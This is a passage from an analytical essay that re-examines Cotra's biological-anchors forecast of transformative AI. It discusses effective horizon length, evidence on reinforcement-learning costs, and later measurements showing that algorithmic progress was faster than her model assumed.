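Cotra also tried a compromise in which examples become rarer as they get longer. A share q of them lasts one second, the same share of the remainder lasts ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 80% and 4.4 years if q is 20%. That difference moves the date in the worked example by more than twenty years, and nobody knew what q was. Cotra had leaned towards thinking that long examples would dominate, but ended up very uncertain.

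Averaging also involves an assumption about how much there is to learn at each timescale, because the formula sets the number of examples from the size of the whole network and then multiplies that number by the average horizon. Cotra pointed out that a long-horizon skill may be simple. She imagined an agent that must master a complicated body to move at all, and then discover that going left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. Learning to move takes many short examples, while learning to keep going left takes very few long ones. OpenAI's Dota program had a horizon of about two minutes but beat people in games that Cotra estimated at about twenty minutes, because its excellent fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

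On one reading of Cotra's genome anchor, a model may need only about 750 million long examples, because the genome stores the results of evolution in about that many bytes. The anchor's median is 3 × 10^33 FLOP, more than four orders of magnitude below the long-horizon anchor's, even though its typical horizon is longer. The number of long examples can therefore matter nearly as much as their length. Cotra doubted that anyone could say what fraction of a network serves a given skill, or even that the question made sense. If it doesn't, the shares in her average don't correspond to anything researchers could measure.

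### A horizon that engineers can shorten

The coffee-making model has a long horizon only if its trainers wait until the coffee is made before rewarding it. They could instead reward each step in the right direction, as Cotra told Filan they usually would. The horizon therefore depends partly on how they set up the training.

Her report describes several ways to shorten the effective horizon length. A model can imitate experts, or learn from the immediate approval of people who know what will help later, much as children do homework to please adults. It can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together, then learn to reach the same result directly, as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did. Some skills learned on short problems also work on long ones. For example, a network that has learned the rules of addition can add numbers of any length. Sometimes the model acts only at the start of a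 task, so its trainers can wait for the result without running it.

Cotra thought these methods would take years to develop, and that horizons of a few minutes were more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. She acknowledged that a more accurate model would shift weight towards short horizons over time, but hers kept the weights fixed. Cutting the horizon from nearly nine hours, the median in her medium-horizon case, to five minutes would reduce training compute by two orders of magnitude and bring the date forward by about eight years in the worked example. Her trend for algorithmic progress probably doesn't include this reduction, because she based it mainly on image classifiers, which get feedback immediately.

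Trainers can use intermediate rewards to shorten the effective horizon only if those rewards track the final goal. Cotra's definition counts a misleading reward as a reason for a longer horizon. People know which steps lead to a cup of coffee, but they know much less about which decisions in a company's first month will make it succeed. A model learning to found companies may therefore get a useful reward only once the company has succeeded or failed.

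### A range that fills the gap

Cotra told Filan that her report helped to justify a distribution with a single hump, between the dates predicted by the two camps she kept meeting. A sceptic might suspect that she chose the range of horizons to produce that hump. The medians of the lifetime anchor, the three neural-network anchors and the evolution anchor are almost evenly spaced, with successive medians three to three and a half orders of magnitude apart.

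Cotra's stated reasons for the two ends of the range have nothing to do with the gap. One second was close to the shortest horizons in use, and a billion seconds is longer than our ancestors needed to grow up and reproduce. She admitted that dividing the range into three was "somewhat" arbitrary. Her early preference for long horizons also counts against the suspicion that she worked backwards from a hump in the middle. But the range covers so much of the gap that where a forecaster looks within it depends on the weights, which Cotra set by judgement.

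### Other horizons with similar names

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues used the term "effective horizon" in 2023 for a different quantity in the theory of reinforcement learning. It is roughly the number of steps ahead a learner must search to find the best next action, if it judges the resulting positions by acting at random from there, so it is measured in steps of search rather than seconds of experience.

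METR's task time horizon is easy to confuse with Cotra's effective horizon length. METR's term means the length of task that an AI completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) warns that this is not the length of time an AI can work independently. METR's horizon describes what a finished model can do, while Cotra's describes the feedback in training and is used to estimate how much compute training requires.

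AI Futures Project notes that Cotra's definition of horizon length differs from its own, but the two may be related. It suggests that models struggle with long tasks because they train mostly on short ones, which are cheap to run and easy to grade. Having a model play a billion different ten-hour video games, for example, isn't feasible. It guesses that 90% of training might be next-word prediction and another 9% simple coding problems and short essays.

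Alexander's retrospective confuses effective horizon length with the length of the tasks a model can do. He reasoned that METR had shown AI completing tasks that take people hours, so the short-horizon anchor, which is based on seconds, was "ruled out". But the anchor assumes that a brain-sized model could become transformative through training with feedback every few seconds or minutes, not that it could do only tasks that take seconds. If AI Futures Project is roughly right about the training mix, models that learned mostly from very short examples can now do hours of human work, which is evidence for the anchor. The remaining 1% of the mix might still raise the average horizon a good deal. Also, no one has trained a model on the scale the anchor requires. Even if algorithms have become a thousand times more efficient since 2020, a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to one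 of 10^29 FLOP in 2020, which is a hundredth of the short-horizon median.

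## Whether learning long tasks takes that much more computation

Cotra's formula multiplies the computation for the whole training run by the effective horizon length. If the average example lasts a year instead of a second, training takes about 30 million times as much computation, which delays the date in the worked example by 31 years. Her critics mostly accepted that some skills take a long time to test, but they doubted that every training example had to be long, since a model could learn most of what it needs from short ones.

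### Learning the basics from short examples

Kokotajlo and Carl Shulman both discussed this with Cotra, and she thanked them in her 2022 update for helping her think through what short-horizon training could look like. Developers begin with pretraining, in which a language model predicts the next word of ordinary text, and then train it on a much smaller number of tasks, some of which give no feedback until the end. The costs of these stages add up instead of multiplying:

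total cost ∝ (short examples × their length) + (long examples × their length)

For a brain-sized model, Cotra's data formula gives about 6 × 10^14 examples. If each lasts one second, adding 20 million year-long examples would double the computation. The long-horizon anchor assumes that all 6 × 10^14 examples last about a year. A person learns from far fewer than 20 million year-long projects, but nobody knew in 2020 how many a pretrained model would need.

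One reader of Cotra's report tried to calculate how much computation pretraining would save, using a formula that OpenAI researchers had fitted to models that learned to write code after pretraining on English text. Under this formula, a larger pretrained model needs less new data. With long examples ten million times the length of the short ones, the reader found that making the model about a thousand times larger would cut the total computation by a factor of 16. But the calculation left out that a model a thousand times larger also takes a thousand times more computation on every long example. Once that is included, enlarging the model saves nothing. The reader had warned that the formula might not apply to such large models or to such different tasks. So the calculation doesn't refute the objection, but the critics did need evidence that pretraining lets models learn long tasks with little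 computation.

### Splitting a long task into short ones

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) asked what people could have built with 2020 methods if computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster. One of his five answers was a language model with 10^17 parameters that would work on long tasks in small steps. Its users would write a library of short functions for it, some to divide a task into parts, some to do the parts and some to combine the results. To check an article, for example, the system would extract the factual claims from each paragraph, write a web search for each claim and compare the results with the text.

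Kokotajlo called such a system a bureaucracy and proposed to improve it by artificial evolution. He would run 50,000 bureaucracies for 100 million function calls each, keep the best, and repeat this for 50,000 generations. At one call per second, each trial lasts about three years, so the horizon is longer than the median of the long-horizon anchor. But the process uses only 2.5 billion trials, while Cotra's formula would require about 7 × 10^16 examples for a model of this size, more than ten million times as many. His method needs so few because the model has already learned language and reasoning from short examples, and the long trials only select good ways of organising its work.

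Kokotajlo estimated that the search would take about 10^35 FLOP. A commenter pointed out that he had counted each function call as a single token, when most calls would process many more. If a call averages 1,000 tokens, the search takes about 5 × 10^37 FLOP, close to the long-horizon median of 10^38. But Kokotajlo had picked the number of trials to use up an imaginary budget, and a much smaller search might work as well.

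Considering all five of his designs together, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that 10^35 FLOP would be enough for transformative AI. Cotra's distribution implied about 50%, and Joe Carlsmith later gave 65%. Kokotajlo calculated that even raising the probability from 50% to 80% would make Cotra's median about ten years earlier. His designs were guesses, and he presented them as a way to test readers' intuitions.

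A general objection to splitting tasks up is that a system that can do every part of a job may not know what the parts are. But managers seem to divide projects in much less time than the projects take, which suggests that planning can be a short task too. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog guessed in 2026 that most work could be divided into eight-hour pieces. If so, an AI that could reliably do eight-hour tasks should soon be able to handle well-specified projects of almost any length.

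"Reliably" is a demanding condition. Suppose a year's work consists of 250 one-day pieces and a single mistake ruins the project. An AI that succeeds at 90% of the pieces would almost never finish, and it would need to succeed at 99.7% of them to have an even chance. Dividing the work therefore helps most when the AI can check each piece and redo the bad ones.

### An experiment with handwritten digits

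*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) reports what appears to be the first direct test of Cotra's assumption about horizons. The researchers, then at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning to train networks on three simple video games, a one-on-one version of Dota 2, and a toy task that uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They varied the horizon only in the digit task.

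At each step of that task, the network sees a digit, names it, and earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The digits come in random order, so no answer affects later rewards. The researchers lengthened the horizon by changing how the learning algorithm assigns credit. With a horizon of 1, the algorithm credits each reward only to the answer that earned it. With a longer horizon h, it also credits the reward to earlier answers, and the credit shrinks with each step back by a factor of

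γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

The experiments used horizons from 1 to 256. A longer horizon makes learning harder because the algorithm mixes the useful reward with later rewards unrelated to the answer.

Their theory predicted that this noise would grow roughly in a straight line with the horizon. If the noise, measured as variance, is twice as large, the algorithm can cancel the difference by averaging over twice as many samples. The data requirement should therefore also follow a straight line:

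samples needed = a + b × h

Here a is the data needed to learn the digits when credit is perfect, and b × h is the extra data needed because credit is imperfect. The researchers counted how many digits each network had to see before it got 99% of the training set right, and the counts followed the line closely. The fit was worse for large networks and short horizons. At the shortest horizons, the number of digits needed fell as the horizon grew, which the researchers attributed to poorly tuned training settings.

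This result supports both sides. When the horizon is long enough for b × h to be much larger than a, doubling the horizon doubles the data, as in Cotra's formula. At shorter horizons, the fixed amount a is a significant share of the total, so doubling the horizon less than doubles the data. Suppose a is a thousand times b. Raising the horizon from 1 to 100 then increases the data by only about 10%, and raising it from 1 to a billion increases the data a millionfold instead of a billionfold.

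Hilton and colleagues wrote that their result "validates and refines" Cotra's analysis. They didn't know whether the fixed part of the training requirement ever becomes negligible in realistic tasks. They also found that the horizon mostly changed how much training a network of a given size needed and had little effect on how that amount grew with size. This fits Cotra's decision to treat the horizon as a separate factor. A network of the same size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits with a horizon of 1. They thought longer horizons could explain much of that gap, but the two tasks differ in many other ways.

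The digit task leaves out exploration and pretraining, which both matter a great deal for long tasks. A network that guesses digits at random is right about a tenth of the time, but an AI that acts at random will never found a successful company, so it may get no useful reward to learn from. The need to explore could therefore make real long tasks harder than the straight line implies. Pretraining could make them easier. The networks in the experiment all started from scratch, and the researchers expected pretrained ones to need less experience.

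On this second point, *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, written at Epoch AI, argues that applying Cotra's formula directly to a long task overestimates the computation, because developers can pretrain on other tasks or use a curriculum that starts with easy versions. It suggests calculating the computation for each stage of training with that stage's own horizon, though its author hadn't tested this. In the comments, the author added that people learning to run a company get much of the relevant feedback in far less than months or years. But nobody knew how to divide that skill into shorter ones and measure each, so the author would keep a broad range of horizons and lean towards the short end.

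Later research has made reinforcement learning more predictable. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues forecast how training runs in the games Starpilot and Craftax would perform at up to a hundred times the scale they had measured. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites the digit experiment to support a curriculum that lengthens an agent's attempts as it becomes more competent. Forecasters most want to know how large b is for a pretrained model on real work, and the best evidence on that comes from commercial language models.

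### What Cotra conceded in 2022

In her 2022 update, Cotra gave much more weight to short horizons, mainly because she had lowered her standard for transformative AI. She had previously pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, including scientific research. Shulman, Paul Christiano and others persuaded her that automating most of the work in machine learning would be enough. If AI could speed up AI research manyfold, the field would soon produce the more capable systems she originally had in mind.

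This change weakened her case for long horizons, which had rested mainly on meta-learning, the training a model would need to pick up new skills as efficiently as a person. A model that writes code and runs experiments could stay close to what it had seen in training. Code is also unusually good training material because there is a huge amount of it, companies could record their engineers' keystrokes to get more, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself. A biology paper, by contrast, omits much of the thought and trial and error that went into the experiment.

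She also gave explicit weight to an anchor she called "GPT-N", which assumes that a transformative model takes about as much computation as scaling a language model up to roughly the size of the brain. Developers could also use reinforcement learning, if it needed far less data than pretraining. GPT-N has a horizon of about one second, compared with a typical 32 seconds for the original short-horizon anchor. This cuts the computation required by a factor of 32, which moves the forecast about six years earlier in the worked example.

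Cotra did not concede that meta-learning had become cheap. She said she had seen little evidence that developers could train a model to master skills that take people a long time, at much less cost than she had estimated. Nor had she seen standard training methods learn from as little experience as people do. She rejected two examples that others had offered:

- GPT-3 could translate a sentence after seeing a few translations in its prompt. But it already knew both languages, and a bilingual person would understand the task immediately.
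- EfficientZero, a game-playing system, needed a couple of hours per game to learn facts such as which way the paddle moves. She thought a person would understand these in about a minute.

Some readers thought the second comparison was unfair, because an adult has already spent years watching things move and collide. Cotra said she would be convinced by a model that trained on various video games and then learned an unfamiliar one decently in a few hours. She would also be convinced by a model that performed well on language tasks after training on only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime.

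Her concession was therefore mostly about which abilities the first transformative system needs. She still thought that training a model to learn efficiently would take a lot of computation, but she now expected this to happen later, after coding models that learn less efficiently had sped up the research.

Commenters questioned whether those models would speed up AI research enough. One argued that AI research is often short of computation, not labour. On two of the benchmarks where fast progress had impressed Cotra, the gains came mainly from applying fairly ordinary techniques with massive amounts of computation. Another commenter doubted that many small improvements to existing methods would add up to a new learning algorithm. Both doubts are about how much automated researchers could achieve, and neither is a reason to think they need training on year-long examples.

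### Long tasks since 2025

By 2026, models trained mostly on short examples could do long tasks. Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning it would complete about half of the tasks that take people that long. She didn't take the exact number literally, because the tests included few tasks of that length and often relied on guesses about how long people would take.

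Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026, models would have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people years or decades, if the software is easy and cheap to check. At 90% reliability, it expected them to complete only tasks that take people hours or days. One would expect such a large gap if models do long projects as many shorter pieces and sometimes fail to recover from a mistake.

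Pretraining alone doesn't produce these abilities. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that the early stages of training gave its model MAI-Thinking-1 broad knowledge but didn't specify how it should solve long tasks. Microsoft then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) says that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pretrained model than its predecessors, and takes this as a sign that OpenAI expected more from additional reinforcement learning than from additional pretraining.

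Developers still haven't found a way to produce models that learn as people do without using a lot of computation. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, describes an industry that builds training environments to teach models particular skills in advance, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this work would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job by themselves. This supports Cotra's view that efficient learning is hard to achieve. It also shows that developers can work around the problem for many skills by teaching them one at a time.

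### What reinforcement learning costs

The main argument that learning long tasks will keep requiring a lot of computation comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. In 2025 he compared how much information a model gets from pretraining and from reinforcement learning for the same amount of computation. In pretraining, every token can provide a few bits. In reinforcement learning on a task that the model either passes or fails, it gets at most one bit per attempt, and an attempt may take thousands or millions of tokens. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning provides between a thousand and a million times less information per unit of computation.

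This is close to Cotra's original reasoning, since information per FLOP is inversely proportional to the length of the attempt. But a bit of information from a long task may be more useful than a bit from ordinary text. Much of what a model learns in pretraining concerns spelling, names and other details that matter little for the task. A pretrained model may already be able to do each step and need only a few bits to learn which approach works.

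In early 2025, reinforcement learning typically took 1% to 10% as much computation as pretraining. For GPT-5, an outside estimate puts pretraining at about 3 × 10^25 FLOP and reinforcement learning at between 2 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^25. On that estimate, learning long tasks raised the total computation to between 1.07 and 3 times what pretraining alone took. If pretraining has a horizon of one second, Cotra's way of averaging gives the whole run an effective horizon of 1.1 to 3 seconds, near the bottom of her short range.

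These totals are low partly because reinforcement learning started as a small share of the computation. Increasing it tenfold raises a run's total computation by only 9% if it began at 1% of the total, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if it began at half. Pretraining resembles the fixed amount a in the digit experiment, and the largest developers may now be reaching the point where b × h matters as much.

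As a rough calculation, suppose that reinforcement learning already uses as much computation as pretraining, that its typical attempt corresponds to a day of human work, and that longer tasks need the same number of attempts. The table compares this case with Cotra's formula, in which the horizon multiplies all the training computation. It counts a day as eight working hours and measures the delay from a model with pretraining alone.

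| Length of task | Extra computation, Cotra's formula | Delay in the worked example | Extra computation, long attempts added | Delay in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 29,000 times | 19 years | 2 times | 1 year |
| One month | 580,000 times | 24 years | 21 times | 5 years |
| One year | 7 million times | 28 years | 250 times | 10 years |

If today's typical attempt corresponds to an hour of work instead of a day, the delays for month-long and year-long tasks grow by nearly four years. In that case, between a quarter and a half of Cotra's original penalty remains for these tasks, measured in orders of magnitude. The delay for month-long tasks may matter most for AI research, because Redwood Research thought progress might start to speed up substantially once AI could do such tasks with 80% reliability.

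The least certain assumption is the number of attempts a model needs to learn a task. Month-long tasks could need many more attempts if the model rarely succeeds and can't tell which of its decisions caused a failure. But they could need fewer if it can practise the parts separately and check its work along the way, as it can with much of software. The extra computation is therefore likely to stay largest for work where both are difficult, such as running a company or choosing a research direction whose results take years to appear.

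## Algorithmic progress was faster than the model assumed

Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the computation required roughly every two and a half years, the rate used in the worked example. Nearly everyone who has measured algorithmic progress since 2020 has found a faster rate, which brings the forecast forward by years.

### One paper and an adjustment

Cotra's section on algorithms, which Astral Codex Ten reprints, relies mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They took six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and trained each on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, until it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 system. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Based on a curve fitted to the six results, the computation needed halved about every 16 months.

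Two other pieces of evidence supported the same conclusion. The running time of commercial software on a standard set of optimisation problems had halved about every 13 months for 21 years, on fixed hardware. Katja Grace surveyed progress in six areas of computing in 2013, and Paul Christiano told Cotra that her results were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then slowed the rate to a halving every two to three and a half years, for two reasons. Large groups of researchers had worked directly on these narrow benchmarks, but nobody could work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model, because nobody had trained one. Progress would have to come indirectly, for example from techniques that reduced the compute needed for image classifiers. A transformative model might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language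 and motor control, before its total training compute halved.

She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of this adjustment, and that some readers would reasonably adjust in the other direction.

Cotra's judgement that algorithms would improve more slowly for a transformative task than for ImageNet delays the training run in the worked example by about eight years. If algorithms instead halve the compute requirement every 16 months and chip prices stay on their old trend, the buyer can afford the run in 2037 rather than 2045.

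### Early doubts about the rate

The blogger nostalgebraist's main complaint was about hardware trends, but he noted in passing that the algorithmic forecast deserved little trust, because Cotra had hardly researched it and had taken it from one paper on image classifiers. He credited her for admitting this but thought she had spent her time on the wrong things.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, put the halving time at 1.3 to 1.6 years in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). He argued that transformers, the networks behind language models, were improving faster than vision models. He also thought Cotra had missed the gains from what he called "software for hardware", such as compilers and programming libraries that get more out of each chip, and from the help that AI systems would increasingly give to AI researchers.

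Hobbhahn's inputs moved the median year in Cotra's spreadsheet from 2052 to 2036. Faster algorithmic progress accounts for only part of this change. He also assumed that a transformative model would need about a third as much computation per second as the brain, whereas Cotra had assumed ten times as much as the brain, and he gave less weight to the evolution and genome anchors. He assumed that chip prices would halve every 2.8 years instead of every 2.5, which pushed the date back. In the worked example, his rates for chips and algorithms bring the date forward by only five to seven years. He later withdrew his pessimism about chips because he had counted only their performance on 32-bit numbers, and AI developers mostly use shorter ones.

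Forecasts from a 2022 tournament on existential risks came close to Hobbhahn's figure. About thirty "superforecasters" (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) predicted how much more efficiently researchers would train ImageNet classifiers by 2024 and 2030. Hadshar calculated that their answers imply a halving every 1.6 years. The superforecasters were more conservative than Cotra about chip prices and spending but expected faster algorithmic progress. However, their forecasts were only for ImageNet and included no discount for a broader task.

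### Measuring it again

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* re-examined progress on ImageNet with about a hundred models instead of six, and used a statistical model to separate the contributions of algorithms, computation and data. It estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling computation every nine months, with a 95% interval of four to 25 months. Cotra's fastest assumption, that the computation required halves every 24 months, is barely inside that interval.

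In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI published the estimate of algorithmic progress in language models that most later work cites. According to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), they used data from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to pretrain a model to a given level of performance fell about threefold a year.

Benchmarks had been a problem for this kind of study, because models soon score close to 100% on each one and researchers then have nothing left to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

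capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is how much capability a developer gains by adding computation to an unchanged recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

To estimate k, they needed families of models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. They had enough data for only three families, all generations of Meta's Llama, and the average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, which implies a gain of about sixfold a year (e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6). Among the models with the best recipes for their time, whatever their size, they found a gain of about ninefold a year.

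Because k divides the exponent, a small change in it makes a large difference. The first two Llama generations give fivefold and fourfold gains a year, and the third gives twentyfold. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the twentyfold figure and were inclined to distrust it. Their full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold a year. In the worked example, no progress puts the date at 2070, and fiftyfold a year puts it at 2023.

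The highest estimate is for matching capabilities that earlier models had already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* looks at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of capability with less computation than any model before them, and finds efficiency gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. A commenter under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depends mostly on Llama 3.1-405B and the Grok models, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for poor algorithms with enormous amounts of computation. Later developers could easily match such models with less computation. This effect is real and matters for how quickly rivals catch up, but it is little help in estimating the computation needed to reach a level for the first time, which is what Cotra's model needs.

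The table applies these rates to the worked example from 2020 onwards. Everything else stays the same, including the $100 billion budget and the requirement of 10^34 FLOP.

| Source of the rate | Fall in computation required, per year | Year affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example, close to Cotra | 1.3-fold | 2045 |
| Superforecasters, ImageNet | 1.5-fold | 2039 |
| Hernandez and Brown, unadjusted | 1.7-fold | 2037 |
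| Epoch AI, ImageNet | 2.5-fold | 2031 |
| Epoch AI, language models to 2023 | 3-fold | 2030 |
| Ho and colleagues, frontier of capability | 6-fold | 2027 |
| Ho and colleagues, best recipes | 9-fold | 2026 |

The last two dates don't mean that transformative AI should be here already, since no developer has spent $100 billion on one training run. But the faster algorithms have improved, the more the absence of transformative AI counts against the low anchors. If they have improved sixfold a year since 2020, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 5 × 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is hundreds of times the lifetime anchor's median and half of the short-horizon anchor's. At threefold a year, it is equivalent to 7 × 10^28 FLOP, which is still well above the lifetime anchor's median but far below the short-horizon anchor's.

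### Why Cotra's figure was too low

In his Astral Codex Ten retrospective, Alexander blames the choice of task. He argues that matching AlexNet was an easy goal for which researchers had already found the obvious improvements, and that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks at the frontier.

The measurements support this only in part. In doublings a year, the rate is 0.4 in the worked example, 0.75 in Hernandez and Brown's data, 1.33 in Epoch AI's study of ImageNet and 1.58 in its study of language models. Cotra's adjustment accounts for about 30% of the gap between the first figure and the last. About half came from Epoch AI measuring ImageNet again with more models, and only about a fifth from switching to language. Some of that half may reflect Alexander's point, because Epoch AI also looked at levels of accuracy well above AlexNet's. Even so, a forecaster who had kept to image classifiers,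 waited for the larger dataset and made no adjustment would have estimated 1.33 doublings a year, which is much closer to the language model figure than to the 0.4 in the worked example.

### Gains that grow with scale

All of these estimates treat an algorithmic improvement as a fixed multiplier, worth the same to a small training run as to a large one. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that this is wrong for one of the most important improvements, the transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how developers replaced the LSTM, an older type of language network, with the transformer in 2017 and 2018, and how the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. The other big gain it describes is the Chinchilla correction of 2022.

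The dates of these two gains matter because Cotra's model counts progress only from 2020. The transformer was already in use by then, so its benefits belong in the model's 2020 compute requirement, even though they raise any average rate of progress measured from 2012 onwards. Chinchilla came later, so it counts as progress in the model.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the measurement problem with invented numbers. A new design might save only 10% of the computation in a run of 10^20 FLOP but 75% in a run of 10^25. A researcher who tested it only at the smaller size would call it trivial, even though it would be a major advance at the larger size. The computation Cotra estimates a transformative model would need is many orders of magnitude more than any run so far has used. Savings that grow with scale could therefore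 be larger for such a model than anyone has measured, although nobody can check that they keep growing.

The best evidence on small runs comes from Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They took the best public training recipe and the best public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models with combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the six years, and better models and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient.

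If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Hernandez and Brown coincidentally also found a 44-fold gain, but over seven years. The 3.7-fold gain alone halves the compute needed about every 3.2 years, which is within Cotra's range. So someone who defines algorithmic progress narrowly and tests it on small training runs can still get a rate like hers. But developers also benefit from better data, and their runs are millions of times larger.

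Recent statements from developers are mostly about how much of AI progress comes from algorithms, rather than how fast algorithms are improving. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, though he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for 60% or 80% of progress.

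Algorithms can account for a high share of progress while improving at a modest rate if computation grew slowly. Computation grew only 1.7-fold a year between GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and 10^26 FLOP in 2026, the upper end for most of that year's Claude models. At that pace, a share of 60% to 80% implies that algorithmic efficiency grew roughly two- to ninefold a year. That range rules out Cotra's rate but fits nearly all the later measurements.

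### Crox's comparison

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model in which AI systems speed up AI research as they improve. With his original settings, the model predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. In early 2025 John Crox replaced some of those settings with newer estimates, mostly from Epoch AI, which moved the date to about 2030. The table shows the growth rates in his comparison next to Cotra's.

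| Growth per year | Cotra, from 2025 | Davidson's original settings | Epoch AI's figures, used by Crox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 2.5-fold |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3-fold | little growth | 1.35-fold to 1.6-fold |
| Physical computation | 1.9-fold | about 2-fold | 4-fold to 5-fold |
| Algorithms | 1.2-fold to 1.4-fold | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 2.3-fold to 2.6-fold | 2.5-fold | about 12-fold |

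Epoch AI's figures for spending and price don't quite multiply to its figure for physical computation. Developers also lengthened their training runs, a factor neither Cotra nor Davidson had included.

Alexander's diagnosis in Astral Codex Ten starts from Crox's work but gives different totals, 10.7-fold for measured growth and 3.6-fold for expected growth. His measured figure is close to Crox's 12 and comes from multiplying 3.6-fold growth in physical computation by 3.0-fold growth from algorithms. His expected figure is harder to explain, since both forecasters' long-run rates are near 2.5. He may have repeated the figure for physical computation by mistake or averaged in the faster growth that Cotra expected before 2025.

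Her forecast of a billion-dollar training run in 2025 implies, at her chip prices, that physical computation would grow about fourfold a year from AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP in 2019. Epoch AI later measured the same rate. Alexander is therefore right that algorithms were her main error for the years up to 2025. She forecast slower growth in spending only after 2025, and five years of fast growth don't show how long investors can keep it up.

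He is wrong to say in his retrospective that Crox got the 2030 date by putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model. In Crox's own account, those numbers alone move full automation only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the training requirement. He estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, though he admitted that this was hard to ground in evidence. Davidson's model assumes that going from 1% of tasks to all of them takes about six orders of magnitude of effective compute. Working forward from 2024's systems, Crox cut the requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, counted with 2022 algorithms.

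The lower requirement alone moves the date to 2032, and both changes move it to late 2028. Crox then allowed for growth to slow as training runs became harder to pay for, and considered scenarios with dates from 2026 to 2035, which average 2030.

### How much the requirement still matters

Crox's results suggest that the anchors, which Cotra spent most of her report on, still matter despite the 15-year shift that the growth rate caused in the worked example. The lower requirement moved his date by eight years, and the faster growth moved it by between five and six.

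The date depends on both the compute requirement and the growth rate, as the worked example shows. The next table gives the date for the median of each anchor above the lifetime anchor, first at the original growth rate and then with algorithms improving threefold a year.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Original rate | Algorithms improving 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2032 | 2025 |
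| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 2043 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2047 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2062 | 2037 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2074 | 2042 |

The example's fixed budget again makes the short-horizon dates too early, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the dates themselves. Moving from the short horizon to the long one delays the date by 29 years at the original rate and 12 years at the faster rate, and 12 years is still a long time for a company or a government to plan around. At the faster rate, each order of magnitude in the requirement shifts the date by 1.7 years instead of four.

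Correcting the rate has the same effect as lowering the requirement by 3.6 orders of magnitude, which is 15 years of progress at the original speed. This reduction is almost exactly the distance between the medium-horizon and short-horizon medians, so Cotra's error about algorithms was about as serious as choosing the wrong one of two neighbouring anchors. Someone who thinks the anchors could be off by ten orders of magnitude, as Yudkowsky might, would consider the anchors the bigger problem.

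These dates also depend on fast growth continuing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithmic progress depends on investment in computation, because researchers need computation to find and test new methods. If they are right and spending on computation slows around 2030, algorithmic progress will slow too, and a forecaster who extrapolates both at their recent rates will overestimate both. The dates for requirements that developers could reach before a slowdown would barely change, but the date for the long-horizon or evolution anchor could be many years later.

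### Whether the gains carry over

The faster rate makes the forecast depend much more heavily on algorithms. In the original example, chips and algorithms each contribute a factor of 1,000 to closing a millionfold gap. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they contribute a factor of about 60,000 by 2030 and chips only 16. The forecast then depends on whether algorithms that reach a given score on today's benchmarks with 60,000 times less training compute would also reduce the compute needed to train a transformative model by the same factor.

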